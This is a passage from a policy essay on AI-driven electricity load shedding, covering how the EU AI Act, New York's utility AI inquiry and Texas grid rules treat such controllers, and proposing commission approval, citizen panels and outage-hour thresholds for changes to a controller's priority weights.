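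A review can't undo an outage, but it can change how the next shortage is handled. A running tally of past outages, like the one Kody and colleagues tested, would make some of those changes automatically. For people who were injured or whose equipment failed, compensation may matter more.

### The EU AI Act and electricity supply

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in the operation of electricity supply. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

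The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, does not qualify.

An automatic load-shedding controller would probably meet the definition on both grounds, since it exists to prevent a wider collapse and could cause one if it failed. A program that only looks for the cheapest mix of power plants is harder to classify, because it optimises performance but a bad enough mistake could still leave people without power.

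Draft guidelines from the European Commission define this category narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The company using it must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate law, so the same software at an undesignated utility would fall outside the category. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The draft was also written before the new definition became law.

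The Commission's examples for electricity, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, classify some quite similar software differently. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not when it detects them for an operator to check. Systems that warn the control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads are not high-risk either, nor are demand forecasts. In several of these examples, the operator's presence is part of the reason the software is not considered high-risk, which assumes that the operator has time to check its output and does so.

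None of the electricity examples deals with deciding whose power to cut. The closest parallel is a traffic-light system that can give some road users priority over others. The AI Act Service Desk classes it as high-risk because a malfunction could cause accidents or block ambulances, but does not discuss whether the priorities are fair to those who wait.

The same gap would affect load shedding. A controller that blacks out C in every shortage because C has the lowest weight is doing what its designers asked, so a test for failure would not detect a problem.

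The Act does reach some distributional choices through its rules on bias. Developers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias that is likely to endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The amending law lets them use sensitive personal data for this, under strict safeguards, if other data isn't adequate. Such data could help reveal that a controller imposes more outages on an ethnic minority. It is less clear that the duty would cover a rule that cuts off homes with a low value of lost load, or customers at the far end of a line.

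Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and interrupt them, but if a controller acts in half a second, an operator can intervene only after the first power cut. Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but it exempts critical infrastructure. A utility therefore doesn't have to carry out the assessment in the Act that comes closest to identifying who will be harmed.

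McCann FitzGerald adds that a system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly, though one used by a public authority must comply by August 2030. A utility that installs a controller in 2027 therefore has a reason to call every later retraining a minor change.

### New York's inquiry and North American grid rules

When New York's utility regulator began its inquiry in September 2026, it did not clearly know how much AI utilities were using. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that utilities must list their uses of AI and disclose their policies and procedures for it. The regulator will then judge those policies against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

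The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition seems to cover an ordinary optimiser with written weights. But a utility could list a program and describe how it is tested without disclosing what the program minimises.

The regulator's list of risks includes "algorithmic biases", false outputs, cyberattacks and poor transparency. The regulator is concerned about how these could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. That concern would easily cover a biased outage forecast that sends repair crews to the wrong place, but it might not cover a reliable controller that always cuts power to the same neighbourhood, unless the regulator decides to examine that too.

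ERCOT's case for machine learning in real-time operation also rests on speed and accuracy. Its white paper describes what the technology can do but does not set rules for using it. Older North American documents on load shedding, such as ERCOT's rules on relays and critical circuits and NERC's advice on grading critical customers, are more direct about who loses power. They presumably apply whether a relay, a person or a learned controller cuts the power.

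| Rule or document | Safety and accuracy | Who loses power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covers systems that count as safety components | Reaches bias that threatens health or rights, or is unlawful |
| New York inquiry | Covers all AI uses at the state's utilities | Could reach it through "algorithmic biases" |
| ERCOT's white paper | Promotes faster, better-informed decisions | Sets no rule |
| ERCOT's load-shedding rules | Set the amount and speed of cuts | Spread relays by area and protect critical circuits |

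A regulator who wants to supervise a controller's priorities may therefore achieve more by adding to existing load-shedding rules than by waiting for general AI law.

### Who should set the weights?

Engineers know which cuts the network can carry out and how changing one weight will affect the rest. That is a reason to involve them, but it gives them no special insight into whether an hour without power is worse for a factory or for 1,000 homes. Utilities know their circuits and customers better than anyone, but they may want to keep large customers happy or avoid cutting off the neighbourhoods most likely to complain.

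Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide who gets priority. But they act slowly and don't know how the circuits are laid out, so a simple exemption, like the one proposed in Texas for hospitals and nursing homes, can have unintended effects. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting a principle and leaving the numbers to others, as Texas partly did when it let its utility commission lower the threshold for large loads.

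A utility commission can hold hearings, employ specialists and revise a number within months. In the United States, a state commission is the natural choice, since FERC's decision on PJM's data-centre plan left decisions about cutting power to retail customers with the states. But hearings favour organised groups, because most households don't attend. In Virginia, the data centre industry is helping to draft the rules on when utilities may cut power to data centres.

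The public already has some influence on outage priorities. Texans can apply for critical-care status, and thousands of people have said in surveys on the value of lost load what they would pay to avoid an outage. But an application concerns one household and these surveys concern respondents' own power, so neither covers how a utility should treat everyone else.

The utility or regulator could put that question directly to a citizen panel. It would choose residents by lot, pay them for their time and let them question engineers, doctors and businesses. In the example of the three districts, the panel would only have to say whether the sum for a household's hour without power is below $6, between $6 and about $28, or higher, because the range determines whether C, B or A loses power.

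A panel of twenty people may not include anyone who depends on a ventilator, and whoever writes its briefing can steer the result. Panel members are also unelected, so they should recommend weights rather than set them. It would be reasonable for the legislature to decide the principles, a panel to advise on the hard comparisons, the commission to set the weights after a public hearing, and the utility to apply them. If the commission rejected the panel's advice, it would have to explain why.

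### When a change needs approval

The commission also needs a rule for later changes, because engineers often adjust software. It could approve a package that contains the weights, the limits on outages, the rules for protecting circuits, the tie-break and the fallback plan. The package would come with a record of how many hours of power each district would lose in 500 simulated shortages.

Any change to the package would count as a change of policy and need approval, as would any other software change that raised a district's expected outage hours to more than 10 per cent above the approved record. Engineers could make other changes, such as installing a faster solver, improving a forecast or retraining the controller, without approval, provided they logged the change and the test results.

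The second condition is there for retraining, which can shift burdens while every weight stays the same. These invented results show how.

| District | Approved version, hours a year | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | +5% |
| B | 6.0 | 4.5 | −25% |
| C | 7.0 | 8.5 | +21% |

A rule that covered only weights would allow this. Under the 10 per cent test, the utility would have to justify the increase in C or retrain the controller.

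The comparison has to be with the version the commission last approved, not just with the previous one. If each of six retrainings added 4 per cent to C's outages, none would trigger a review on its own, but together they would add 27 per cent. The commission should also keep some of the simulated shortages secret, so that a utility can't train a controller to do well only on the test.

Random variation between training runs makes the test harder to apply, because two runs with the same settings might give results for C that differ by more than 10 per cent. If five runs leave C without power for anywhere from six to nine hours, whoever picks one of them is deciding how long C's outage lasts. The utility should therefore show the commission all five runs rather than raise the threshold until such differences no longer count.

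Some burdens will shift for physical reasons. If engineers discover that the line into C can carry less than they thought, C's outages may rise by more than 10 per cent whatever the weights are. The commission can't refuse the new measurement, and the software should use it immediately. The commission can still decide whether C should get a higher weight in shortages where the line's limit doesn't force the cuts, or whether the utility should pay for a better line.

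### Urgent fixes

The strongest practical objection to requiring approval is that it takes time, and lives may depend on a quick change. When San Antonio's utility found in 2021 that it had cut power to water pumps, nobody should have had to wait for a hearing to protect them.

An emergency clause can deal with this by letting the utility make any change at once to protect life or prevent a wider blackout. The utility would have to tell the commission within a day and could keep the change for 30 days. The change would then lapse unless the commission approved it, and the utility could not renew it on its own. If the controller itself had a serious fault, the utility could also switch to the approved fixed plan while engineers repaired it.

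Approvals that utilities are likely to need repeatedly can become standing permissions. For example, after the 2021 storm, ERCOT changed its rules to let utilities use spare relay circuits for manual cuts without asking each time.

The arrangement would still delay some worthwhile changes. A new controller might cut total outages by 30 per cent but increase C's by 12 per cent, and everyone else would have to wait while the commission considered C's objection. If a storm arrived in the meantime, the delay would cause harm. The commission can shorten the wait by setting a deadline for its decision, but eliminating the wait would also eliminate C's chance to object.
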